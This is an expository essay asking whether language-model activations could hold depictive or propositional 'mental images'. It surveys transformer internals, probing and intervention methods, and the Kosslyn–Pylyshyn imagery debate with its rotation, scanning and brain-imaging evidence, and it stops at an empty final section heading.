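# Do language models have a mind's eye? Depictive and propositional readings of model activations

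## Mental images, model activations and the question of format

A mental image is a representation of how something looks or is laid out, formed while the thing is out of sight. When asked how many windows their house has, many people say they walked through the rooms in their mind and counted. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton asked a hundred people, in a questionnaire reprinted in Crump Lab's *Mental Imagery*, to think of that morning's breakfast table and consider the picture that rose before their "mind's eye". Language models also answer questions about the layout of things that nobody has shown them. Whether they have anything like a mind's eye depends on what happens in their activations, the lists of numbers they compute between reading a text and continuing it.

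Counting a house's windows from memory raises questions of content, format and experience. Content is what a representation is about, in this case the house and the position of its windows. Format is how the representation encodes that content. A map and a list of directions, for example, can encode the same route in different formats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* uses the example of a red apple on a green table. Many parts of a picture of that scene stand for parts of the scene, but very few parts of a sentence about it do.

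The question of experience is whether anything appears to the person. Some people report that nothing does, which is called aphantasia. Arcangeli (2024), in *Mental Imagery*, notes that they still perform quite typically on several tasks that psychologists take to require imagery, such as counting the windows of one's house. Good performance doesn't establish what a person experiences, because people with aphantasia may reach the answer in another way or may have images without being aware of them.

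Experience is also a doubtful guide to format. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn notes in *Mental imagery* (2002) that people looking at a scene have the impression of a detailed panorama, yet experiments show that they take in very little from a single glance. He expects introspection to be no more reliable about mental images. The term "mental image" adds to the confusion. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* points out that writers use it for the experience, for a picture-like representation behind the experience, and for a representation of any sort behind it, often without saying which. This discussion concerns only content and format, and nothing that follows depends on whether a language model experiences anything.

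### One scene in two formats

Take a cup standing to the left of a book on a table, seen from above. A small grid can represent the scene, with C for the cup and B for the book:

```
. . . . . . .
. C . . . B .
. . . . . . .
```

So can a list of statements:

```
ON(cup, table)
ON(book, table)
LEFT-OF(cup, book)
```

The grid is depictive, or picture-like. Each part of a depictive representation stands for a part of the thing shown, and distances among the parts reflect distances in the thing. The list is propositional, or language-like, because it consists of discrete symbols joined by rules. According to Kirby and Kosslyn's *Thinking Visually* (1990), a depictive representation has only one kind of symbol, the point, and its points are combined just by being placed side by side, while a propositional representation may have any number of kinds of symbol and needs explicit rules for combining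 them.

Adding a spoon to the fourth column of the middle row takes one new mark on the grid, and anyone looking at it can then see, without being told, that the spoon is right of the cup, left of the book and halfway between them. The list needs a new statement for each of these relations, or rules for inferring them. With twenty objects there are 190 pairs to cover. Kirby and Kosslyn's own example is the shape of a Doberman's ears. A person with a depictive image of the dog can inspect the ears and answer "pointed", while a person with only a list must have already stored that fact.

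The list can leave out details that a grid must include. LEFT-OF(cup, book) doesn't specify how far apart the two objects are, but a grid that shows the cup to the left of the book must also place them some distance apart.

If the list gave each object's column and row, as in AT(cup, 2, 2) and AT(book, 6, 2), it would hold all the information about position that the grid holds, and subtraction would recover the distance. A language model's correct answer to a spatial question therefore does not reveal the format behind it. Finding parts of a representation that stand for parts of the scene does not help much either. Pylyshyn observes that any representation composed of meaningful pieces has such parts, and the symbol "cup" does stand for the cup. The definition of "depictive" must therefore rely mostly on its clause about distances to separate the two formats.

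Stephen Kosslyn has argued since the 1970s that human mental images are depictive, while Pylyshyn has argued that nobody has shown them to be anything but propositional. Pearson and Kosslyn (2015) concluded in *The heterogeneity of mental representation* that people can use both formats. Kirby and Kosslyn reserve the word "image" for depictive representations, which would settle the question of format by definition. It is better to use "mental image" neutrally, for a certain kind of content whose format is still an open question.

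### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks with a stack of similar layers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each layer then updates the list for every token. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, and it typically has thousands of entries.

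Each layer makes two additions to the activation. The first comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. For every token the layer computes a query, compares it with a key for each token in view, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then adds a mixture of information from those tokens, in proportion to the weights. The other addition comes from a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, write the whole step, leaving aside some rescaling, as

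h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ stands for the activations after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for their value once attention has made its addition. The running total that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. After the top layer a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the last token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a next token on the basis of these scores, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

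Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once. If a position could attend to the one after it, the model could copy the answer instead of predicting it. Designers therefore set the attention weights on later tokens to zero, both in training and in use. In "The cup is to the left of the book", the activation at "cup" cannot contain information from the words that follow, so the full scene cannot be present before the word "book".

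Information also moves only upwards through the layers. What the model computes at layer 30 cannot reach layer 10, even for later tokens, except through the tokens the model writes, which enter at the first layer like any others. This limits any comparison with human imagery. A person who pictures the cup and then moves it seems to revise the picture in place. A transformer cannot revise the activations it computed for earlier tokens, so it has to construct the new layout at a later token.

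A vision-language model takes images as well as text. In the common design, a separate network called the image encoder divides the picture into square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. An adapter converts these lists to the length the language model uses, and they join the text tokens in the sequence as image tokens. A picture 336 pixels wide and high, in patches of 14 pixels, becomes 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 image tokens. These usually enter the sequence row by row, so a patch and the one directly below it are 24 places apart, and the model needs further information about position to recover the columns. The resulting activations represent a picture in the input, so they are not yet mental images, which would have to represent something that no image token shows.

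### Probes, features and interventions

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Suppose they run a model on a thousand sentences that place a cup to the left or right of a book, and record the activation at the last token of each. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a set of learned weights and outputs "left" or "right". If it does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about which side the cup is on. A flexible enough probe can score well by memorising, so careful researchers also train a probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better the original probe does.

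A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to be active for one recognisable concept. An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and the strength of a feature is how far the point lies along the feature's direction. Barez and colleagues give the example of a quantity inside the model that is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and that shifts the output towards or away from blue things when researchers change it. Individual neurons seldom track one concept this closely, and many respond to several unrelated ones, so researchers look for directions that run across many neurons. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers must then interpret each entry from the texts that activate it. The method assumes that concepts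 correspond to straight directions, which Barez and colleagues consider a useful approximation that fails for some concepts.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can add a direction, remove it, or swap in its value from another text. In the cup example, they might run the model on a sentence with the cup on the right, take the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction, and insert it while the model processes a sentence with the cup on the left. If the model's answer then places the cup on the right, that part of the activation influences the answer. A failed intervention is less informative, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Successful interventions are also limited as evidence, because the change may have disturbed other features.

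### Decoding and use

Researchers need interventions because a successful probe shows only that information is present. The probe in the cup example may have detected only the word "left". The sentence "The book is to the right of the cup" would test this, because it describes the same layout without that word. Even a probe that does track the layout may have found information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

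*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) examined the gap between decoding and use in grammar, including sentences such as "Anna promised Ben to leave", where Anna is the one who is to leave. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it reports a perfect probe score of 1.000 on this relation but only 0.792 for the model's own behaviour, so the model went wrong in about a fifth of cases even though its activations contained the information.

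A probe can also decode a property accurately when that property explains little of the variation in the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reversed the usual procedure and tried to reconstruct activations from known properties of the input. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could recover the speech sounds, yet those sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variation in the activations. The model may still use them, since a later layer can pick up a faint signal.

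Some researchers now measure whether an activation contains information separately from whether the model uses it. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) first calculates how much better a linear probe predicts the correct next token than a baseline with no access to the activation. It then repeats the calculation with the model's own unembedding in place of the probe, and treats the result as the information that the model uses. This second measure looks too narrow for mental images. A code for the cup's position might direct attention in the middle layers without ever favouring a particular word. The measure would miss such a code, but interventions could detect it.

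Philosophers have proposed a similar requirement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. On that account, a layout that a probe can decode but that the model does not use in its processing is not a representation, so it cannot be a mental image, whether depictive or propositional.

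### Two hasty inferences

An intervention can show that a model uses a layout without showing what format the layout has. Williams and colleagues distinguish the content of a representation from its vehicle, the internal state that carries the content, and point out that people use the word "feature" for both. Probes and interventions mostly establish content, whereas format depends on how the vehicle is built.

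A model trained on words need not have word-like internals. Training specifies the inputs and scores the outputs, but the steps between can be whatever reduces the error. Similarly, a person who has only heard a route described can still draw a map of it. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and add that it need not correspond to anything people can name. Methods that translate activations into vocabulary tokens are not evidence of word-like internals, because they return words whatever the underlying format. The internals could still be propositional, since a set of directions in activation space could function as symbols.

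A representation is depictive only if distances among its own parts reflect distances in the scene. Activations are points in a space with distances between them, but this doesn't show that the model has a picture inside, because every activation has a geometry, whatever it is about. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, though refusal has no visual appearance.

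Even a grid stored in a computer may not be depictive. Pylyshyn argues that nothing in such a data structure makes two cells adjacent. A program can fetch the cells in any order, and they count as neighbours only because a programmer stipulates that they do. The same stipulation could apply to a list of sentences. How far this argument applies to a trained network is open to dispute, since no programmer sets the rules and the model's own operations may or may not respect the distances. But the warning still applies to the most common kind of result. When a probe recovers the positions of the cup and the book, a researcher can plot both on a screen. The plot is a picture, but the model may hold only two pairs of numbers, AT(cup, 2, 2) and AT(book, 6, 2).

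## The case that mental images are depictive

Kosslyn's theory allows locations to be stored as coordinates, as in AT(cup, 2, 2). In the computer simulation that Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) built, long-term memory stores an object's appearance as a list of coordinates. A procedure must read the list and fill in the corresponding cells of an array, and only the pattern in the array counts as the mental image. The theory is therefore about a temporary state, and it still allows propositional memory a large role.

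Kosslyn and colleagues define a depictive image by the correspondence between its parts and spatial relations and those of the object it shows. Such an image must give any shape some size and orientation, just as the grid had to place the cup and the book some distance apart. They therefore expected size, distance and orientation to affect how long people take to answer questions from a mental image. These properties should make no difference if the image merely accompanies the real processing, like the lights that flash on a computer while it adds.

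### The visual buffer

In Kosslyn's theory, mental images form in a medium called the visual buffer, which seeing also uses. The array in the simulation models this buffer. Kosslyn and colleagues began from the metaphor of a screen on which a computer displays stored data, then adjusted the array to fit experimental results. Activation is highest at the centre and falls off towards the edges. The cells are coarse, so small details disappear. The array is also limited in extent, which they inferred by asking people to imagine walking towards an object until its image overflowed. Larger objects overflowed at greater distances, and for objects in pictures the visual angle at overflow stayed roughly constant. A pattern in the array starts to fade as soon as it appears, and keeping it takes effort. In a complex image, the first parts may vanish before the person has refreshed the last.

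To imagine a detailed chair, the simulation first draws a rough chair in the array from the stored coordinates. It then looks up propositions about chairs in memory and finds that chairs have cushions and that a cushion lies flush on the seat. A procedure called FIND searches the array for the pattern of points that makes up a seat, and another procedure works out the cushion's size and position and adds it. If FIND fails, perhaps because the image is too small, the simulation leaves the cushion out. The simulation also uses FIND to answer questions, such as whether the chair has arms. The theory needs no inner viewer because its "mind's eye" is this kind of pattern-finding.

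Two experiments support the idea that people build images from parts in this way. Kosslyn and colleagues described the same figure to one group as two overlapping rectangles and to another as a central square with four squares attached. The time people later took to imagine the figures rose with the number of units in the description. In the other experiment, people looked at a block of letters and heard it described as "six columns of three" or "three rows of six" only after it was gone. Those who heard the first description took longer to imagine it. A propositional account can explain both results at least as easily, since a longer description takes longer to process. Both results concern how people form images, so the case for a depictive format has to rest on what people do with an image once they have it.

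Defenders of the depictive view do not believe that there is a literal screen in the head. In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978) point out that an image is not an object and has no physical length. By distance in an image, they mean distance that the image represents in the way that the representations behind seeing do. The space of an image may be literal, as on paper, where two marks lie some centimetres apart, or functional, where distance consists in the work that the system must do to get from one place to another. The simulation's array is a functional space. A computer can store neighbouring cells anywhere in its memory, but the scanning procedure shifts the pattern across the array in small steps, so a distant point takes more steps to reach the centre than a near one.

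Pylyshyn objects that nothing in a data structure makes two cells adjacent. Defenders of the depictive view answer that the operations on the structure make them adjacent. This is fair, but it means that nobody can establish that a representation is depictive by looking at the representation alone, and it doesn't explain why the operations should work in small steps.

### Rotation

The best-known evidence for small steps predates the theory. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing depicted ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two objects had the same shape, with one rotated 0 to 180 degrees relative to the other. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so participants could not answer by spotting a distinctive feature.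 They pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

For objects of the same shape, the average response time rose almost linearly with the difference in orientation, from about one second at 0 degrees to between four and six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. Shepard and Metzler calculated an average rotation rate of roughly 60 degrees per second. Participants made errors on only 3.2 per cent of trials, and all of them said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

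Some pairs differed by a turn in the plane of the picture, like a photograph rotated on a table. Others differed by a turn in depth, which changes the drawing in a much more complicated way, yet people took no longer to compare them. People therefore seem to have rotated a representation of a solid object, which a flat array does not obviously allow. The simulation's rotation procedure moves points around a pivot, which is enough for a turn in the plane, but a turn in depth requires information about the third dimension.

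Kosslyn and colleagues explain the straight line by supposing that people transform images gradually. Gradual change lets a person check whether the image has turned far enough. It also limits distortion, which probably grows with the size of each step, and allows the same simple operation to be repeated. These reasons are sensible, but a depictive format doesn't require gradual change. The simulation can also erase an image and redraw it at the new angle, which they call a "blink" transformation, and this should take the same time for any angle. In their early tests, people told to change an image's size in a blink were generally slower than when they changed it gradually, which might explain why people seldom do it. The rotation times therefore support a depictive format only if we also assume that people transform images gradually. Kosslyn and colleagues concede that such results are not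 difficult to explain without depictive images, but they prefer their explanation because theories of depictive imagery predicted the results beforehand.

### Scanning an imagined map

Distance is a more direct test, because the definition of "depictive" mentions it. Kosslyn had found in 1973 that people took longer to shift their attention between two parts of an imagined object when the parts were farther apart. But people also passed more parts when they went from the motor of an imagined speedboat to its anchor than when they went from the motor to the porthole, so they might have been going through a list of parts.

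Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball separated the effect of distance from the effect of the number of items scanned. In their first experiment, twelve students imagined three letters on a line, focused on one end and then shifted their attention to a named letter. That letter was about 5, 10 or 15 centimetres away on the original drawing, with zero, one or two letters in between. Distance and the number of intervening letters each independently increased the time students took. An ordered list would explain only the effect of the intervening letters.

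Their second experiment used a map of a fictional island with seven objects on it, including a hut, a tree and a well. The researchers placed the objects so that the 21 distances between pairs all differed by at least half a centimetre. Eleven students practised drawing the map until they could place every object within 0.64 centimetres of its true position. They then imagined the map and focused on one object. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck flying to it in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. The correlation between distance and average response time was 0.97.

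Another eleven students learned the same map and began each trial by focusing on an object in their image, but they only had to decide, as fast as possible, whether the second object was on the map. Distance now made almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.09. This is evidence against a network of facts in which distance slows every search. But because the effect depends on the instructions, critics can argue that people know longer journeys take longer and might time their responses to match.

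A third group of eleven students makes that explanation harder to defend. The researchers told them to zoom in on the first object until the rest of the island had disappeared from view, and to be sure to "see" the second object before answering. The researchers didn't mention scanning or a flying speck, yet the correlation with distance was 0.89. However, this group was not reliably slower than the students who imagined the speck, which counts against the theory because zooming in should have lengthened every distance in the image. Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball suggest that following the speck may have slowed the earlier group down, or that the two groups scanned at different speeds.

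Thirty years later, Borst and Kosslyn (2008) compared scanning across visible displays with scanning across imagined ones and found that the rates were highly correlated. They infer that people represent images and visible things similarly. The correlation would also arise if people had an accurate sense of how fast they scan visible displays and reproduced that speed when scanning imagined ones.

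If mental images are depictive, large parts should also be easier to find than small ones, and this prediction is harder to attribute to instructions. Claws are more strongly associated with cats than heads are, and people who were only verifying facts confirmed that a cat has claws faster than that it has a head. In experiments by Kosslyn and colleagues, people who looked for the parts on a mental image of a cat found the head faster. A list sorted by strength of association cannot produce both orders. Defenders of propositional images would have to suppose that people also use a second list, sorted by size, or deliberately delay their answers about small parts.

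### A D, a J and an umbrella

Response times are an indirect measure, and participants can influence them. In *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989) instead tested whether people could discover something in an image that they had not knowingly put there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sartre and Wittgenstein held that this is impossible because an image contains only what the person already had in mind.

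The researchers read instructions to twelve students, who never saw the figures. In one item, the students imagined a capital D, turned it 90 degrees to the left so that its straight side was at the bottom, and placed a capital J beneath it. The result looks like an umbrella, with the D as the canopy, the stem of the J as the shaft, and its hook as the handle. The students' later drawings showed that eleven of the twelve had assembled the figure correctly, and ten of those eleven had recognised an umbrella in their mental image before drawing it.

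Students also had to guess the final object after each step. Nobody guessed the umbrella before adding the J. Across all six items, no guess was correct after the first step, and only three of 72 were correct after the second, all for an hourglass that needed just one more rotation. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, students assembled the wrong figure on 14 trials and did not name the intended object on any of them. Success therefore depended on building the right figure, not on associations with the words in the instructions.

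People were much less successful with some of the other items. Only one of the eight students who correctly assembled a pine tree from an H and a triangle recognised it, and none of the four who assembled a clock face did. In the earlier experiment, students who built the right figure but failed to recognise it usually did recognise it once they had drawn it on paper, so people evidently get less from a mental image than from a drawing. Slezak's *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?* also questions the 1989 findings on methodological grounds.

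Even taken at face value, the umbrella result establishes less than a depictive format. Finke and colleagues ask the reader to compare two machines that photograph a checkerboard and record whether the pieces form an X. One erases its picture and the other keeps it. If someone later asks whether the pieces also formed a tilted plus sign, only the second machine can find out. The students resemble the second machine, because "D" and "J" are names of letters and nothing in those names entails an umbrella. They must have kept information about the shapes. But a list of strokes could hold that information as well:

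```
LINE from (0, 0) to (4, 0)
ARC  from (0, 0) over (2, 2) to (4, 0)
LINE from (2, 0) to (2, -4)
HOOK from (2, -4) to (1, -4)
```

A program that compared this list with stored descriptions of objects could recognise the umbrella without filling in an array. Finke and colleagues rule out the view that an image is nothing more than its interpretation, but they say that their point does not require pictures in the head. The task is still useful because it tests for geometric information without relying on response times, and researchers have since given it to language models.

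### Layout in the early visual cortex

Brain activity could settle whether mental images are depictive, which response times cannot. The early visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, is laid out like the retina, so things close together in view activate cells close together on the cortical surface. Dijkstra (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery*, reviews the evidence that imagining something can produce activity with the same layout. If it does, the distances in a mental image are literal distances across the cortex rather than ones stipulated by a programmer.

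The clearest example is a 2004 experiment by Klein and colleagues, which Dijkstra describes. People in a brain scanner looked at horizontal and vertical bow-tie shapes and later imagined them. Imagining a horizontal bow-tie activated the part of the early visual cortex that represents the horizontal midline of the visual field, and imagining a vertical one activated the part for the vertical midline. The location of the activity thus corresponded to the layout of the imagined shape. Other groups have reported similar results with imagined letters and domino patterns.

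Neuroscientists also use decoders, their counterpart of probes. They train a decoder to tell from brain activity which of several things a person is looking at, then apply it while the person only imagines them. Decoders trained on activity in the early visual cortex have identified imagined gratings, letters, objects and shapes. In 2015, Naselaris and colleagues described artworks as combinations of small striped patches and measured how the early visual cortex responded to such patches during viewing. They then used these measurements to identify which artwork a person was imagining. Because the patches have particular positions and orientations, the result suggests that imagery includes fine visual detail. Like any probe, though, a decoder shows that the information is present but not whether the person uses it.

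One objection is that many studies find no activity in the early visual cortex during imagery, and analyses pooling many studies tend to find it in higher visual areas. Dijkstra answers that average activity is the wrong measure. Each cell in the early visual cortex responds to a tiny part of the visual field, so if participants imagine a tree at a different size and place on every trial, different cells respond each time and the average shows little. Signals from higher areas may also work by suppressing irrelevant cells, so total activity could fall while the pattern still carried the image.

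Her other answer is that many mental images contain few details. In a 2023 study by Bigelow and colleagues, people imagined a person walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. The researchers then asked about details such as the colour of the ball, and most participants had not imagined most of them. Dijkstra concludes that imagery can recruit the early visual cortex but doesn't always do so.

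That conclusion is plausible, but unless researchers can measure detail separately, it could be used to excuse any negative result. Vividness reports and task demands offer some help, because decoding from the early visual cortex works better in people who report more vivid images, and activity there is more common in tasks that call for fine visual judgements. An image that lacks colour can also still be depictive, as a line drawing is. A missing size or orientation would be a more serious problem, because by the 1979 definition a depictive image must include both for every shape it shows.

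### Cells that respond to seen and imagined objects

Brain scanners measure the combined activity of many cells. Fleming and Dijkstra point out in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (2026) that seeing and imagining could activate the same region through separate circuits that lie side by side. Wadia and colleagues tested this in 2026 by recording single cells. According to The Public's Radio's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path*, the participants were 16 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. They looked at hundreds of pictures and later imagined some of the objects, while the researchers recorded from the ventral temporal cortex, a higher visual area involved in recognising objects.

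To describe what the cells responded to, Wadia and colleagues, in *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, passed the pictures through AlexNet, an artificial network for image recognition. They reduced its internal responses to each picture to 50 numbers, which gave each object a position in a 50-dimensional space. They report that about 80 per cent of the visually responsive cells used an "axis code", meaning that each cell has a preferred direction in the space and its firing depends on how far an object lies along that direction. Of 107 such cells examined in the imagery task, 43 became active again, and their responses followed the same axes. The researchers could reconstruct the imagined objects from these responses.

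*Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery* notes that activity in this part of the brain during imagery may partly reflect what people know about an object, particularly when they rely on a verbal strategy. Fleming and Dijkstra report that a visual code explained the cells' activity better than a semantic one, which largely answers this doubt about earlier studies. They also think 40 per cent is probably a lower bound on the overlap, because the recordings contain noise.

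However, the cells do not provide evidence of a depictive layout. Two objects are close together in the 50-dimensional space if AlexNet represents their appearance similarly, wherever they are in a scene. A preferred direction in this space is much like a feature in a language model, and a set of these directions can specify how an umbrella looks without any part of the code standing for the handle. Results from brain scanners have the same limitation. *Multivariate cross-classification* describes experiments in which a decoder trained on seen letters could tell whether people were imagining an X or an O from activity in another higher visual area. The decoder worked for letters at several positions in the visual field, so the shared pattern identified the letter's shape and not its location. *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex* states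 explicitly that similar patterns in seeing and imagining do not establish what form the representation takes.

A defender of depictive images can accept all of this. In perception too, higher areas respond to a chair from many viewpoints, while the early visual cortex registers its exact edges. According to Dijkstra, the current consensus is that signals from higher areas produce the activity in the early visual cortex during imagery. The cells that Wadia and colleagues recorded could then help generate the image, much as coordinates and facts do in Kosslyn's simulation. On this view, the depictive image is in the early visual cortex, and the single-cell evidence supports the theory but doesn't show the image's format.

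### Is the debate over?

Pearson and Kosslyn subtitled their 2015 paper "Ending the imagery debate", but they claim only that people can use both depictive and propositional formats. A single clear case of a depictive image would refute the view that all images are propositional, and the bow-tie experiment is a good candidate. Such a case would not show that every mental image is depictive, or that people rely on depictive images to count windows or recognise an umbrella. Researchers have also decoded imagined content from the early visual cortex of people with aphantasia, so decodable activity there does not guarantee that a person experiences an image.

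Brain damage is roughly equivalent to an intervention, and the evidence from it is less favourable. Dijkstra discusses patients with damage to the early visual cortex who can still form mental images. If the visual buffer were in that region and imagery depended on it, they should have lost the ability. She suggests that these patients use the remaining higher areas to form images without fine detail. If so, they should do badly on imagery tasks that require precise judgements of position or orientation. Dijkstra says that controlled experiments with such patients are still needed to test this.

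Kosslyn's functional definition allows another defense, since a buffer need not be a flat sheet of cells and could depend on some other part of the brain. But the retina-like map was attractive because it made distance in an image a physical distance in the brain. Without it, researchers would have to show from how the brain operates that moving between two imagined places takes more processing when they are farther apart.

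## The case that mental images are propositional

Pylyshyn denies that moving between two imagined places has to take longer when they are farther apart. He argues that people who take longer are imagining a journey, and could just as well imagine jumping straight from one place to the other. His wider position, which he calls the null hypothesis, is that thinking with mental images uses the same propositional representations and processes as any other thinking, and differs only in that its content concerns how things look.

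Pylyshyn admits that "in [his] heart of hearts" he doesn't believe imagery is quite like other reasoning. But he holds that nobody has yet explained the difference adequately, so the burden of proof is on those who propose a special format. Much of the case for propositional images therefore consists of arguments against depictive ones. *Visual Imagery*, a philosophical paper on whether images are visual in format or in content, rejects his attempts to say what is distinctively visual about their content.

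### Images that come already interpreted

In *What the Mind's Eye Tells the Mind's Brain*, the 1973 paper that started the dispute, Pylyshyn argued that mental images are already interpreted. Someone who half remembers a room forgets a lamp or the colour of the curtains. If the memory were like a photograph, it could also lose a corner of the picture, including half of whatever was shown there.

Pylyshyn argues that a mental image, like a list of propositions, can also leave out details that a picture must show. For example, a picture of two objects side by side must show which is on the left, and a picture of a crowd must contain some exact number of people.

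Pylyshyn suggests writing nine random letters in a three-by-three grid and reading them in various orders, then trying the same with the grid in your mind. In the imagined grid, the diagonal from bottom left to top right is extremely difficult to read, although on paper it is as easy as a row. The difficulty would make sense if people stored the letters as a list, row by row. It would also make sense if the image faded before they reached the last letter, but he replies that people seem to hold the much more complicated island map in mind long enough to scan it.

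Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis, replying to Pylyshyn in 2002, say that no defender of depictive images believes they preserve the earliest stages of vision. They hold that images are made of organised units and have limited capacity. This answers Pylyshyn's argument fairly well. A map with printed labels has been interpreted, but it is still depictive because distances on it reflect distances on the ground. Pylyshyn's argument is effective against the view that images resemble raw photographs, which Kosslyn does not hold.

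The other early argument is that a picture is useful only to someone who can see it, so a picture in the head seems to need a person in the head, who would need another picture. Pylyshyn, in *Representation of Knowledge*, complained that most psychological theories of representation contain a "small person with his eyes on a screen". Kosslyn's simulation avoids this regress by matching patterns. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis claim that the brain also avoids it, because early visual cortex sends signals to areas that compare them with stored memories, which doesn't require an inner viewer.

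Pylyshyn objects, following the philosopher Peter Slezak, that a program may contain a box labelled "attention" that does far less than human attention does, so the label can hide the need for an intelligent viewer. This is a reasonable complaint about how much the simulation explains, but it doesn't show that depictive images need a viewer in principle.

### Simulating what one would see

When people imagine a yellow filter sliding over a blue one, many see green where the two overlap. They could make the overlap any colour they liked, though, and people who don't know how filters combine generally get it wrong. The colour therefore comes from what the person knows or remembers, and isn't evidence about the medium of the image. Pylyshyn (1979) makes a similar point about weight. If people imagine heavy objects accelerating more slowly than light ones, nobody concludes that some images are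 heavier than others.

Pylyshyn explains many imagery results by tacit knowledge, which is what people know, without stating it, about how seeing works. On his account, people asked to imagine something use this knowledge to reproduce what would happen if they saw it. Someone who claimed to have imagined a performance of the *Minute Waltz* in vivid detail, but finished in ten seconds, would not have done what they were asked. Similarly, people told to picture a speck flying across an island know that a longer flight takes more time, and people told to picture a tiny mouse know that its whiskers would be hard to see.

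The participants don't have to guess what the experimenter hopes to find or have a theory of how the brain works. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis cite a study by Denis and Carfantan in which people often failed to predict the results of imagery experiments. But Pylyshyn can answer that people who are bad at predicting experiments may still remember well what looking at a map is like.

But his answer makes it hard to tell whether people have tacit knowledge, since he accepts that asking them will not always reveal it. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis raise the oblique effect as an objection. People find it harder to tell closely spaced lines apart when the lines are slanted than when they are vertical or horizontal, and experiments have found the same for imagined lines. The effect shows up only in the laboratory, so it is hard to see how ordinary people would know about it.

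They also object that tacit knowledge is a theory of content, while the dispute is about format. A person's knowledge of how small things look could be stored depictively. Slezak (2002), who sides with Pylyshyn, concedes something close to this in *What Happened to the Imagery Debate?*, saying that tacit knowledge only points towards a rival theory of imagery and is not one itself. So even if tacit knowledge explained every response time, it would remove evidence for depictive images without supplying any for propositional ones.

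### Cognitive penetrability

Pylyshyn proposes a test for whether a result comes from knowledge or from a fixed medium, and introduces it with the example of a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a pair of long-short pulses. An engineer could take the box apart without learning why. The pulses are Morse code for English words, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent words from another language, the pattern would change even though the wiring stayed the same.

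A result is cognitively penetrable if changing what people believe, or how they understand the task, changes the result in a way that makes sense given the new belief. Such a result doesn't reveal a fixed medium. Inferring a fixed medium from a result that stays the same is a weaker inference, because the result may still come from knowledge that is hard to change, or from fixed features of the mind that have nothing to do with images, such as memory limits.

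Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon applied the test to scanning. They showed people a map with a light at each location and let them switch the lights so that one went off as another came on. The participants then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights. In a second experiment, people focused on one place on an imagined map, heard the name of another, and gave the compass direction from the second place back to the first. Distance again had no effect on response time, even though they had to consult the map and take up the position of the second place.

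Pylyshyn himself says that these experiments "only demonstrate the obvious", because everybody knows they can jump around an image if they want to. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis call penetrability a red herring. They grant that knowledge can influence imagery, but say it doesn't follow that knowledge produces all of imagery's properties. A depictive medium might allow both scanning and jumping, as a paper map does.

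Pylyshyn's case seems strongest here. If people can get from one point in an image to another in the same time, whatever the distance, whenever the task doesn't suggest travelling across it, then distance isn't constraining them, and defenders of the depictive theory have to specify in advance when it will. He adds that the problem would remain even if neuroscientists found real coloured pictures on the visual cortex, because those pictures would not produce the scanning times. To rescue the explanation, a defender would need a task in which distance affects how long people take even though nothing in the instructions suggests that it should.

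Rotation is harder for Pylyshyn to explain. In 1981 he argued that changes in the instructions and task could critically influence both scanning and rotation. By 2002 he thought that rotation was probably not penetrable and that tacit knowledge did not straightforwardly explain it. He suggested instead that the explanation lies in how people have to compute the answer. To find the fourth letter after M, most people step through the alphabet, because they have learned which letter follows each one. Working out how a shape looks after a large turn may likewise require many small steps, whatever format the mind uses to represent the shape.

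He also has evidence that people do not simply turn a rigid picture. The apparent speed of rotation depends on how complex the figure is and on how hard the comparison is afterwards. Eye-movement recordings show people looking back and forth between the two figures, checking one feature after another. This is a plausible account of rotation, but it means the null hypothesis now needs a different explanation for each result, and Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis criticize such explanations as "ad hoc patches".

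### Scanning that nobody asked for

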